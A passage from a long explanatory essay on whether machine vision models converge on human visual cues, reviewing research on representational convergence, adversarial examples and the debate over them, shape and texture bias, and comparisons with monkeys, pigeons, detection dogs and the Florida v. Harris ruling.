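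The argument extends to people only if human vision solved the same problem under the same pressures. Huh and colleagues think it did, because brains also have to extract the structure of the world from images. They also cite reports that networks resemble brains, which a later section discusses. But people use vision to walk, grasp things and read faces, tasks that only partly overlap with labelling photographs. Huh and colleagues also limit their argument to systems that do many things well, and accept that a special-purpose system may do better with shortcuts. The argument therefore doesn't cover a network that only reads chest X-rays, however accurate it becomes.

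Models may also grow alike because their makers share habits. Researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, and they favour designs that suit the available computer chips. If this is why models are similar, we could learn little from their similarity about what other approaches to good vision would produce.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object on philosophical grounds that agreement between models does not show what the models represent. In a puzzle they take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and sometimes when they see a horse in poor light. The state could stand for dogs and occasionally be mistaken, or it could stand for dogs-or-badly-lit-horses and always be correct. The correlation alone doesn't settle which. Similarly, a unit that responds to every ordinary photograph of a cat might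 be responding to the outline or to the fur, and two networks with matching similarities could differ on this. Landau and Keren recommend finding out what each internal state does for the system when the system succeeds or fails at a task.

If strong vision models came to agree more with one another but no more with people, that would be evidence against extending the hypothesis to human vision, but not against its claim about machines.

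### Harder tasks, fewer solutions

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argued in 2024 that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it, so two systems that solve a hard task are likely to be similar. They called this the contravariance principle. It applies to both brains and networks, and biologists reason similarly about eyes that evolved separately.

The principle was informal, since Cao and Yamins did not define difficulty or count solutions. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version for neural networks in *Contravariance Theory*. They measure a task's difficulty for a given layer by the smallest number of units the layer must use to solve it. In many networks, a unit's output is zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises, so a graph of its response has a kink. Roughly, the network uses a unit if the task's images fall on both sides of the kink and later layers depend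 on the unit's output.

Yamins and Nayebi consider two networks where weighted sums of one network's units reproduce the activity of the other's, as in the method for predicting brain responses. They show that if this works at two neighbouring layers, the used units must match one to one, apart from their scale. A weighted sum cannot remove a kink, so each kink in one network needs a matching kink in the other. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires 900 of them, at least 90 percent must have a match.

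They also prove that in minimal networks, which have no redundant units, a match at the last layer implies a match at every earlier layer, apart from rare exceptions. They infer that convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable for hard tasks, if the assumptions hold for brains and learning doesn't favour the exceptions. They leave both conditions for future work.

Minimality is a demanding condition. Large networks usually have many more units than they need, and brains may well have spare neurons too. The proof also assumes a match at the last layer, but whether people and machines match there is part of the question, and they often give different answers on cue-conflict images.

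Conclusions about cues are also limited because the match covers only the images in the task. If cat outlines and cat fur always occur together in those images, a unit that follows the outline can perfectly match one that follows the fur. A really hard task might include images that separate the two, but then the choice of images, rather than the difficulty of the task, would determine which cue is used, as it did with the stars and moons.

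The experimental support comes mainly from networks of one design that differed only in their random starting points. Such networks nearly match layer by layer, but they have far more in common with each other than a network has with a brain. The argument would be weaker if two networks with little redundancy solved the same demanding tasks equally well, but no weighted sum could turn one representation into the other. If models became less like human viewers as they improved on hard tasks, that would be strong evidence against extending the argument to people.

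### Categories that the world supplies

John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, makes a broader claim in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). Most details of a thing don't affect anything far away. The path of a single molecule in a radiator has no noticeable effect across the room, but the radiator's temperature does. Wentworth's hypothesis is that a short summary usually captures everything about a system that matters at a distance, that ordinary human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that many different learning systems will find the same ones. If he is right, a network would learn the category "cat" because the world makes that category useful, even if nobody had labelled the pictures.

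In vision, this gives shape a plausible advantage. An animal's build affects how it moves and what it can climb, and it remains visible from across a street when its fur is a blur. But the right summary depends on what one wants to predict. A vet checking whether a cat is ill may learn more from its coat than from its outline.

The hypothesis is also about categories, and two viewers can share a category while recognising its members by different cues, as people and the networks did in the cue-conflict experiment. Wentworth could therefore be right about concepts even if the cues never converge. The results of Koepke and colleagues give his claim some support at the level of categories. When they averaged all the pictures in each ImageNet category, vision and language models agreed at 0.79 on how the categories relate to one another, compared with at least 0.94 for two vision models.

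Wentworth proposed testing the hypothesis by calculating the summaries for a simulated world and checking whether trained systems learn them. The hypothesis would be less plausible if systems trained in the same world predicted that world equally well using summaries that could not be translated into one another.

### Data that people made

The remaining argument is that machines could inherit human ways of seeing from their training data, whatever reality is like. People take most photographs because they think a scene is worth recording. They usually put the object near the middle, upright and in focus, and their cameras record three colours because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor. Other people then write labels and captions that name what people notice. A network trained to predict those words has to keep the distinctions that people draw but can discard many others.

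Some evidence fits this well. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP models, which learn from pictures with captions, matched language models more closely than other vision models did. The match weakened after further training on ImageNet labels. Burgert and colleagues found that models trained on images and text came closest to people in their use of cues.

The evidence from colour is harder to interpret. Language models trained only on text arrange colours much as people perceive them, with orange near red and far from blue. Huh and colleagues obtained roughly the same arrangement from how often colours occur together in photographs, and they treat this as a sign that text and photographs reflect the same reality. The match fits equally well with the idea that machines inherit human ways of seeing from their data, because people wrote the text and chose what to photograph.

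Training on data made by people has not been enough to make networks see as people do. People took and labelled the photographs in ImageNet, yet the networks trained on them still followed texture rather than shape in the cue-conflict test. A label names the object but does not show which part of the picture justifies the name. A caption may mention pointed ears, but as Koepke and colleagues note, text captures the layout and texture of an image only to a limited extent. A network could therefore learn to give the same names as people while relying on cues that no caption describes.

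The influence of human data may also be uneven. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models, which turn passages into lists of numbers, agree more closely about common English words than about rare ones. The loss of agreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as sampling error would be. If this pattern in words also holds for images, machines should resemble people most on things that people often photograph and describe, and least on things like a rare tumour.

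One could test the argument by training a network without captions or labels on pictures that nobody framed, such as footage from a camera that runs continuously on a vehicle. If that network came to use human cues as much as a captioned one does, human framing and naming would not be the cause, which would support the Platonic hypothesis. If it used them less, the Platonic hypothesis would not explain why machine vision resembles human vision. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for medical and satellite images rely more on colour and texture. This is weak evidence that networks inherit human cues from the way people frame and name pictures, but medical and satellite images may just contain different useful cues.

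## Why might better machines keep using cues that people ignore?

People who expect machine and human cues to stay different point out that training strengthens a network's use of any cue that predicts the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that, to a network that sorts images into categories, a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural than any other equally predictive pattern. If photographs contain predictive patterns that people ignore, the network will learn to rely on them, and more training of the same kind will not stop it from doing so.

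### How an invisible change can alter the answer

The main evidence that networks use such patterns comes from *adversarial examples*, which are images that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a network misjudges them, while people see little or no change. In a well-known case, a network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after an alteration smaller than the smallest brightness step that a standard image file can store (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*).

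Making such an image takes the same kind of calculation as making an attribution map. For each number in the image, the attacker calculates whether raising or lowering it would increase the score for the wrong category, then shifts it slightly in that direction. Suppose, for simplicity, that shifting any one of an image's 150,528 numbers by one step changes the score by 0.0001. If every shift increases the score, it rises by about 15. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically changing the score by only 0.04.

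Many researchers regarded this weakness as a defect that better training would remove. Ilyas and colleagues propose instead that attackers often exploit cues that really do predict the category but that a small alteration can reverse. They define this for two categories, where the label y is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and f(x) is the strength of a cue in image x:

usefulness = average of y × f(x)

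usefulness under attack = average of the lowest y × f(altered x) that a permitted alteration can produce

Suppose an outline measures 100 in cats and −100 in dogs, while a faint pattern measures 2 and −2, and an attacker can shift either cue by 5. Under attack, the outline's usefulness falls only to 95, but the faint pattern's falls to −3, so the pattern now indicates the wrong animal. Ordinary training considers only how useful a cue is without an attack, and by that measure both cues are useful.

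### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They first trained a ResNet-50 network in the ordinary way. For each training picture, they picked a target category, altered the picture slightly until the ResNet-50 classified it as that category, and changed the label to match. A picture that people would see only as a cat might now be labelled "deer". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

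In one version the researchers picked the target at random, so the visible animal was almost useless to the new network for predicting the label. In the other they used a fixed rule that labelled every cat "deer" and every bird "cat". The fixed rule is the harsher test because the visible animal predicts the label perfectly during training, so a network that learned to rely on it would afterwards call every ordinary cat a deer and score zero.

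| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet, which has fewer categories than the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the right labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with labels shifted by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time on CIFAR-10. So some patterns too faint for people to notice do predict the category of new, unaltered photographs, and a network can learn them even when a visible cue is available. The experiment doesn't show how heavily an ordinary network depends on these patterns, because the alterations probably made them much stronger than they are in unaltered photographs.

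The faint cues may also explain why an image made to fool one network often fools another, since both may have learned the same cues. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures relabelled by the fixed rule. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial images. Machines could therefore be growing more alike partly by converging on cues that people ignore.

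Networks that give up the faint cues seem to lose some accuracy. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network trained to withstand adversarial alterations scored 87.8 percent on ordinary pictures, compared with 94.1 percent for a normally trained one. The same study repeated the relabelling experiment and got 62.0 and 33.4 percent on CIFAR-10.

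### What the critics disputed

The online journal Distill published six comments on the paper. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, began as sceptics but both reproduced the relabelling result. The dispute was mostly about how to explain the result.

Altering a picture towards "cat" might also slightly strengthen the visible cues for a cat. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a simple classifier that could use only cues that a small alteration could not reverse. When trained on the randomly relabelled pictures, it scored 23.5 percent on ordinary ones, so visible cues explain part of the random-relabelling result. When trained on the pictures relabelled by the fixed rule, it scored 6.8 percent, below chance, so the fixed-rule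 result is the better evidence for faint cues.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from unaltered pictures with wrong labels. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it was right on 63 percent of test pictures, and used it to label the 50,000 training pictures. He kept only the 18,768 that it labelled wrongly. A new network trained only on these pictures and their wrong labels was right on 49.7 percent of the test pictures. Wallace concludes that the new network partly copies the old one, because the old network's mistakes carry information about how it judges pictures.

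The original team, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), agree about the copying but think it supports their view. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, they give the example of a network that calls a horse a frog because the background is green. A second network that learns from this mistake will associate green with frogs, which helps it recognise real frogs. The first network has therefore passed on a cue. This seems a good answer to Wallace. In the relabelling experiment, the alterations that carried the cue were nearly invisible.

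*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) limits the claim more. Nakkiran altered pictures to fool one network while ten others still gave the right answer. Newly trained networks gave the intended wrong answer on fewer than 2 percent of these pictures. He then relabelled the pictures by the fixed rule and trained a network on them. It classified 2.5 percent of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 23.7 percent for a network trained on standard adversarial images with the same limit on how much each pixel could change. Nakkiran's alterations exploited quirks of a single network and contained almost nothing that helps classify ordinary photographs.

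Even with the standard images, the new network did not always prefer faint cues. When the limit applied to each pixel, it followed the visible animal more often than the faint cue (40.4 to 23.7 percent). When the limit applied to the total alteration instead, it followed the faint cue more often (33.2 to 27.3 percent).

Engstrom and colleagues accept that both kinds of adversarial example exist, and say they never meant to claim otherwise. Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind is by checking whether an image made to fool one network also affects four others of the same design. When the attacker could change each value by up to 3 steps out of 255, about 40 percent of the successful images had little effect on the other networks, but with a limit of 8 steps, the share was 0.2 percent. So when attackers can make larger changes, they mostly manipulate cues that other networks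 of the same design share.

### Errors, or patterns that people miss?

A network may not be making a mistake by using the faint cues if they predict the category of new photographs. In a 2020 article in Nature Machine Intelligence, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that networks may be detecting patterns that are useful for prediction even though people can't make sense of them. They may also be detecting artefacts, which arise from the interaction between the world and the system that processes it. Buckner compares these with lens flare in a photograph. The flare is not an object in the scene, but someone who understands how it arises can use it to work out where the sun was. He thinks we need to find out which kind of pattern a network has found before we decide whether to rely on it.

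Buckner distinguishes a wrong answer from a bad cue. A network that labels an altered photograph of a cat as a deer is wrong, but the cue it used may work well on unaltered photographs. However, a cue that works throughout one collection may fail elsewhere if it reflects the cameras or the way people gathered the pictures.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose a stricter test, under which a cue is truly useful only if it helps in several kinds of training. They used a network trained on labels to make pictures that contained only faint cues or only sturdy ones. They then trained new networks on these pictures in four ways: with labels, by matching altered versions of the same picture, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, networks trained on the faint cues reached only 31 percent of the accuracy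 that the same kind of training reached on ordinary pictures, compared with 79 percent for the sturdy cues.

Li and colleagues conclude that the faint cues are shortcuts tied to training with labels. This would weaken the case for lasting differences, because many newer networks train without labels. But they also found that adversarial images made to fool networks trained one way rarely fooled networks trained another way, which fits the idea that networks learn different faint cues under each kind of training. They tested the usefulness of cues only from label-trained networks, so their results don't rule out that other networks rely on useful faint cues of their own.

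### Does beating people require other information?

*Low-Pass Filtering* claims that a machine more accurate than people must use information that people don't, which is another argument for lasting differences. This may apply to existing machines, given the *LAION-C* results on distorted images.

But the machine may just use the same cues with less noise, which can make it much more accurate. Suppose viewers tell cats from dogs by a single measure of outline that averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and answer "cat" whenever their measurement is above zero. If the noise in their measurements has a standard deviation of 1, they are right 84 percent of the time, and halving the noise raises that to 98 percent.

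Weighing cues better also helps. Suppose a second cue has the same averages as the outline but twice the noise, and the noise in the two cues is independent. A viewer who weighs both cues equally is right 81 percent of the time, which is worse than using the outline alone. Giving the second cue a quarter as much weight as the outline raises this to 87 percent.

Machines also retain more categories than people do. Elsayed and colleagues mention that typical people may not be able to identify a Chesapeake Bay retriever, which is one of ImageNet's categories. A network trained on many photographs of the breed may recognise it by build and coat, but so could a person with a guide to dog breeds.

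The right comparison for a machine's accuracy is the best accuracy that any viewer could reach from the cues people use, given perfect memory and as little noise as the image allows. A machine that exceeds this limit must be using other cues. Nobody knows the limit for ordinary photographs, but it is surely higher than the accuracy people achieve after looking for a fifth of a second. A task at which people stay at chance however long they look and practise would give better evidence that a machine uses other cues, because lower noise could hardly explain its success there.

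This version of the argument becomes more relevant as machines improve, because once a machine has learned all it can from the cues people use, any further gain in accuracy has to come from other cues. But where human cues are enough for a perfect score, as they nearly are for telling a cat from an elephant in a clear photograph, accuracy alone gives no reason to expect a machine to use others.

### The detail that people leave unused

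Some cues may remain specific to machines because of how human eyes and brains work. As Elsayed and colleagues note, people see sharply only in roughly the central five degrees of their view, and resolution falls steadily outside that area. A network usually receives the whole image at the same resolution. This difference matters most when a person only glances at a picture, since with more time they can look directly at each part.

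Low contrast is harder to overcome. People need more contrast to see very narrow or very wide stripes than stripes of medium width, and they usually can't see a change of one brightness step in 255. A network processes that change like any other difference between two numbers.

People also ignore much of the detail they can see. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023), 14 people and 76 networks sorted photographs into 16 everyday categories. The photographs were grey and low in contrast, and most had noise added at just one of seven scales, from broad blotches to fine grain. For each scale, the researchers found how much noise lowered accuracy to 50 percent. If a little noise was enough, the person or network was probably relying on detail of that size.

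People were sensitive to noise in a band one octave wide, meaning the coarsest detail in the band was twice the size of the finest. Earlier experiments had found similarly narrow bands for recognising letters and stripes. Noise too coarse or too fine to affect people still disrupted the networks, whose bands ranged from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 octaves for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images. In the widest band, the coarsest detail was about 63 times the size of the finest.

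Networks with narrower bands tended to have a higher shape bias. Band width accounted for 29 percent of the variation in shape bias, so these two differences between networks and people may be related. Training against adversarial images made the networks harder to fool but also widened their bands. A network can therefore become more human-like in resisting one kind of alteration while the range of detail it responds to becomes less so.

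A wide band doesn't prove that a network uses information at every scale within it, because the network may just be bad at filtering out noise. But some of the finer detail is useful. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed in their comment on Ilyas and colleagues that a network can learn to classify pictures from fine detail alone, even when the images containing only that detail look meaningless to people. More training on sharp photographs doesn't penalize a network for using such detail, though blurring the images first would remove it.

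### Can alterations made for machines sway people?

People and machines may share more cues than adversarial examples suggest. Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, then showed each one to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds, followed by visual noise. The alterations changed each pixel value by at most 32 or 40 steps out of 255, depending on the version of the task. People could notice the alterations, but when they had time to look, they generally still saw the same thing in the picture.

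In one version, with the higher limit of 40, neither of the answers people could choose was correct. They might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". If the alteration had no effect, they would choose the target category half the time. They chose it significantly more often for all three pairs of categories (cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage).

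In the version with the limit of 32, the right answer was one of the options, and the experimenters compared each alteration with the same alteration turned upside down. The flipped alteration degraded the picture about as much but almost never changed the answers of two networks used as a check. In the sessions with cats and dogs, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the altered pictures than on clean ones, and 22 of the 35 were less accurate than on pictures with the flipped alteration, so the specific pattern affected people as well as machines.

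In Nature Communications in 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues reported an effect with much smaller alterations. They showed people two versions of a picture, each altered towards a different category, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even when neither did. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255.

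These results show that some cues affect both machines and people. They show less about the cues that people can't see, because Elsayed and colleagues deliberately excluded some of these. They gave each network an artificial retina that blurred the picture much as the eye does, so the alterations had to use detail that survives the blur. And a pattern that can sway a forced choice, or mislead someone who has a sixteenth of a second to look, may have hardly any effect when the same person can study the picture.

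### Looking in order to act

People's need to move, grasp things and deal with others may also favour different cues from those used by a network that labels photographs. Someone reaching for a cup needs to know where its edges are and how its handle sticks out, whatever the pattern on its glaze. They also soon find out whether the action worked, which is feedback the network doesn't get.

This could explain why people rely so much on shape, and why training a network on more labelled photographs might not lead it to do the same. It also suggests that machines trained to act, such as robots that handle objects, should use cues more like those people use than machines trained only to classify do.

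But the need to act probably isn't the whole explanation. As Subramanian and colleagues note, people also rely mainly on shape when they learn the names of things. Acting in the world also doesn't guarantee that a machine will use the same cues as people. A robot that always works in the same warehouse could learn to locate each box by the print on its side, which would work until someone changed the packaging.

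### Is the difference built into the network?

The networks' design could also keep their cues different from ours. In the position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), Ali Kayyam, of the chip company BrainChip, argues that purely feed-forward convolutional networks, which pass information from image to answer without feedback, will stay biased towards texture however much data they train on. Their small filters favour local patterns over the arrangement of distant parts. Many also use pooling, which summarises neighbouring values so that an object's exact position matters less, and this discards some of the spatial relations that make up a shape.

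Kayyam tested four kinds of network on drawings of 28 by 28 pixels. In the 5,000 training drawings, squares always had stripes and circles always had dots, so either cue was enough to tell them apart. When he swapped the textures, the networks' answers mostly followed the texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone.

These results don't support the claim about convolution very well. Two of the four designs, a vision transformer and a simple fully connected network, don't rely on convolution, but they also did better with texture alone. Kayyam himself says that any reliance on texture in the fully connected network must come from the data. The experiment also left out the varied training pictures that might have reduced the bias, so it could not show that data will never fix the bias.

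Other experiments suggest that data does matter. Subramanian and colleagues found that some scaled-up convolutional networks had a higher shape bias than most of the others they tested. Retraining on restyled pictures also greatly raised ResNet-50's shape bias. Kayyam replies that such training changes a network's behaviour without changing the underlying mechanism, and that the original bias returns when the images change. Doshi and colleagues' anagram test partly supports him, because such training hardly raised scores on it.

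His strict claim covers networks like ResNet-50, which are still common in medical imaging and on small devices, but not vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. Kayyam calls transformers only a partial fix, because they can give the same answer after a picture's patches are shuffled, even when people can no longer make sense of the picture. Most vision-language models process images with a transformer, so we can infer little from the limits of convolution about which cues they use.

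Kayyam recommends designs with feedback between layers, or with explicit representations of parts and wholes. To test his view fairly, researchers could train one of these and an ordinary convolutional network on the same varied photographs. If both learned to rely on shape equally, including on new kinds of images, architecture would not explain why machines still use different cues from people.

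## What do the senses of other animals suggest?

Animals with very different eyes, ears and noses live in the same places and have to solve some of the same problems, so biology provides older evidence on whether different designs lead to different cues. That evidence partly supports both sides of the argument about machines.

### One meadow, several worlds

A marsh marigold looks plain yellow to a person. A bee also sees ultraviolet light, which the outer parts of the petals reflect and the centre absorbs, so it sees a dark centre that marks the way to the nectar. A dog crossing the same meadow relies largely on scent. *Explosive detection canines in the field* (Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues, 2025) reports that dogs have nearly 300 million scent receptors and can detect some substances at parts per trillion. At dusk, a bat hunts insects there by calling and listening for echoes. Sound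 travels about 343 metres a second, so an echo that returns after 6 milliseconds comes from something about a metre away.

In the early twentieth century, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the world as a given animal perceives it. His best-known example is the tick, which waits on a stem until it smells a mammal's skin, then drops and uses warmth and touch to find a bare patch. The tick ignores nearly everything a person would notice about a deer, but it still finds the deer because hardly anything in a wood except a mammal has that smell.

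So very different cues can work well for a very long time without becoming more alike, as people who expect lasting differences between machines and humans would predict. But most of these animals have different sense organs from ours and want different things from the meadow. A network trained on ordinary photographs gets no ultraviolet, scent or echoes, so any cues it uses that differ from ours must come from the same picture that a person sees.

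Pigeons offer a closer comparison because they can judge the same photographs as people. Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) note in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer* that pigeons can tell male from female human faces, apparently mainly by texture, whereas people probably have other ways of recognising faces that birds lack. Pigeons and people thus give the same answers to the same pictures using different cues, as people and the networks of 2019 did.

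### Eyes that evolved separately

The standard biological example of convergence is the camera-type eye, in which a single lens focuses an image onto a sheet of light-sensitive cells, the retina. Octopuses and vertebrates both have one, though their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had at most patches of light-sensitive cells. Fish and octopuses also have similar lenses. Each is a ball that is denser at the centre than at the edge, which prevents the blur that a uniform ball would produce.

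The two eyes differ in other ways. In vertebrates, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave the eye through a gap in the retina, which creates a blind spot. In octopuses, the fibres run behind the cells, so there is no blind spot. People focus by changing the shape of the lens, while octopuses move it. Most octopuses have only one light-sensitive pigment and probably can't see colour as we do, but they can detect the polarisation of light, which people hardly notice.

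The eyes evolved to be similar where physics allows few ways to form a sharp image, but they differ much more in which properties of light they detect. If machine vision follows the same pattern, machines and people might share early steps, such as finding edges, but still rely on different cues to make judgments. Even the similarities between the eyes are only partly independent evidence, because both lineages inherited the same family of light-sensitive proteins and some of the same genes for building eyes.

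### Monkeys that sort pictures

As with the stars and moons, we need new pictures to find out which rule a viewer has learned. Wang (2026), in *Visual Categorization*, imagines a learner who sees a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other. The rule could be bird versus fish, pink versus grey, or flying versus swimming. Showing the learner a penguin would help, because it belongs with the flamingo if the rule is bird versus fish and with the tuna if the rule is flying versus swimming.

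Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used new pictures in this way to test three rhesus monkeys in *A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization*. Each monkey saw a picture and two grey boxes on a touchscreen fixed to its cage, and earned juice for dragging the picture into the correct box. It had to work out from this feedback alone what the boxes stood for, such as animate and inanimate things. With 96 training pictures, all three monkeys learned to sort animate from inanimate things with about 90 percent accuracy within four to six days.

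They also learned to separate natural from man-made objects, mammals from reptiles and amphibians, people from monkeys, outdoor from indoor scenes, and big objects from small ones, whatever their size in the picture. In the largest tests, they sorted about 1,500 to 3,600 new photographs per rule and got 75 to 93 percent right. They did about as well on kinds of object they had not seen in training as on familiar kinds.

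Zhang and colleagues then removed one cue at a time. On the animate–inanimate rule, the monkeys were still right on 73 to 88 percent of cartoons, silhouettes and close-ups of animals without visible legs. When distortion spoiled the fur, they still told mammals from other animals 70 to 80 percent of the time. But they could not apply the animate–inanimate rule to pictures that kept only mid-level features such as local texture, though people can sort such pictures. Outline seems to have mattered more to the monkeys than texture did, at least on that rule.

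The monkeys failed to master two rules. One separated objects connected with fire, such as stoves and cigarettes, from objects connected with water, such as hoses and bathtubs, with no flames or water in view. The other separated objects from Western and Eastern cultures, such as violins and chopsticks. The monkeys had reached 77 and 88 percent on the training pictures, presumably by memorising many of them, but on new pictures they scored 46 to 64 percent on fire and water and were at chance on culture. Networks trained on images alone scored 53 to 75 percent on fire and water and 46 to 60 percent on culture. CLIP, which was also trained on captions, beat chance on both rules, and people made almost no mistakes.

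When Zhang and colleagues compared results picture by picture across all the rules, the monkeys' pattern was closest to that of networks trained without text, such as AlexNet. People's pattern was closest to that of CLIP and SigLIP 2, another model trained on pictures with text. The likely reason is that conversation and captions connect things such as a hose and a bathtub, which their appearance does not. Neither monkeys nor image-only networks have access to that information.

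The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, though. CLIP and SigLIP 2 also learned from far more pictures than AlexNet did. And because people were nearly always right, a model that was more accurate on the hard rules could have come closer to them for that reason alone. Monkeys may still see much as we do, since the pictures they found hard tended to be those that slowed people down, although the correlations were modest (0.30 to 0.43). One reviewer of the study thought it was still unclear whether monkeys and people were applying the same rules.

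The monkeys' successes matter more than their failures for the argument about convergence. Zhang and colleagues take the successes as a sign that many human categories are already present in images to some extent, so that a viewer without language can find them. This fits Wentworth's claim about categories, which leaves open which cues a viewer uses.

### Pigeons that sort cancer slides

People can use an animal's judgment without knowing what it is based on. Levenson and colleagues showed pigeons pictures of stained breast tissue samples, half of them cancerous. A bird pecked a blue or a yellow button to classify each picture, and got food if it chose correctly. Each bird trained on 24 samples at a time, and average accuracy rose from 50 to 85 percent in 15 days.

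The researchers then mixed in samples the birds had never seen. They gave food for these whichever button a bird chose, so that it could not learn the answers during the test. They ran similar tests with breast X-rays, in which the birds had to detect tiny specks of calcium that can accompany cancer in one task and tell cancerous lumps from harmless ones in the other.

| Task | Days of training before the test | Familiar images, first test day | New images, first test day |
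|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue, lowest magnification | 20 | 87% | 85% |
| Calcium specks | 40 | 83% | 69% |
| Breast masses | 80 | 71% | 50% |

The birds had only memorised the training images of masses. By the end of training, two of the four scored about 80 percent on those images, roughly what a panel of radiologists scored on the same kind of mass. Anyone who judged those two birds by their training scores would have wrongly concluded that they could classify new masses.

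It is not clear which cues the birds used to judge the tissue. When Levenson and colleagues removed the differences in colour and evened out the brightness, another group of four birds learned the training samples just as well but classified only about 70 percent of new ones correctly. Colour or brightness therefore helped but was not necessary. The researchers suspect that the birds relied heavily on texture too, but did not test this separately. Some of the birds' mistakes made sense to a pathologist. The harmless sample they found hardest had densely packed cells, which can look like sheets of cancer at low magnification.

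Strongly compressing the image files also lowered the birds' accuracy from 94 to 73 percent, but accuracy recovered to 90 percent after training with feedback. Levenson and colleagues propose using pigeons to test displays and image compression, not to diagnose patients. Having experts do these tests is expensive, and nobody's treatment depends on the results.

### The horse, the dog and the handler

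People already depend on detection dogs, and the main difficulty in judging the dogs' work is that they may be responding to unintended cues from people. A horse called Clever Hans showed this problem in Berlin in the early twentieth century. He seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof, but the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that he succeeded only when he could see someone who knew the answer. People unintentionally changed their posture slightly as the taps reached the right number, and Hans used this change as a shortcut for knowing when to stop.

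Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, point out that the onlookers also contributed by interpreting what they saw according to their expectations. They looked for both effects in 18 certified teams of a dog and a handler, trained to find drugs, explosives or both. Each team searched four rooms of a church twice. The researchers told the handlers that any room might contain up to three targets, and that red paper marked a target's location in two of the rooms. None of the rooms contained drugs or explosives, but two contained hidden sausage and tennis balls to attract the dogs (UC Davis Health, 2011).

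Over the 144 searches, handlers reported 225 alerts, all of them false. In the rooms with red paper, the alerts clustered at the paper, which drew more of them than the sausage and tennis balls did. But the average number of alerts did not differ between rooms with and without the paper. The handlers had reason to expect a target in every room, so the experiment is stronger evidence that their beliefs affected the location of the alerts than that their beliefs affected the number.

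It also can't show whether the dogs responded to their handlers, as Hans did, or the handlers saw alerts where they expected them. The observers recorded a location when a handler said that the dog had alerted, and nobody independently checked what the dog had done.

*Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* (DeChant, Ford and Hall, 2020) followed up on the earlier study. Professional and amateur teams searched three areas, the last of which was empty. Some handlers knew that there were two targets in all and that one area had none, while others knew neither fact. In the empty area, 40 percent of professional teams and 51 percent of amateur teams gave false alerts, which were no rarer among the informed handlers. This result does not necessarily contradict the earlier study, because informed and uninformed handlers reported similar expectations of finding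 a target there. If the information hardly changed what handlers believed, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of belief.

### A dog's test record in court

In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court had to decide when a dog's alert justifies searching a car. Officer William Wheetley had stopped Clayton Harris's truck, and Wheetley's dog, Aldo, alerted at the driver's door handle. Wheetley searched the truck and found none of the drugs that Aldo could detect, but he did find ingredients for making methamphetamine. At a later stop, Aldo alerted at the same place, and Wheetley found nothing of interest. Florida's highest court held that the police must produce records of the dog's performance in the field, including its false alerts.

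The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. In its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the Court treats controlled tests as better evidence than field records. If a dog fails to alert to a car that contains drugs, nobody searches the car and the miss goes unrecorded. If the dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the dog may still have been right, because the drugs may be well hidden or may be gone but have left a smell. In a controlled test, the testers know where the drugs are. The Court adds that a dog "recognizes an odor, not a drug". A dog can therefore follow its cue correctly even when the cue no longer leads to drugs.

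The court accepted a good test record in place of an explanation of what Aldo smelled, provided the defendant can challenge the test, the dog's results in it, or the particular alert, for instance by arguing that the officer cued the dog. An alert also needs to establish only a fair probability, and an officer then looks inside the car. A judgment that nobody checks afterwards would need stronger support.

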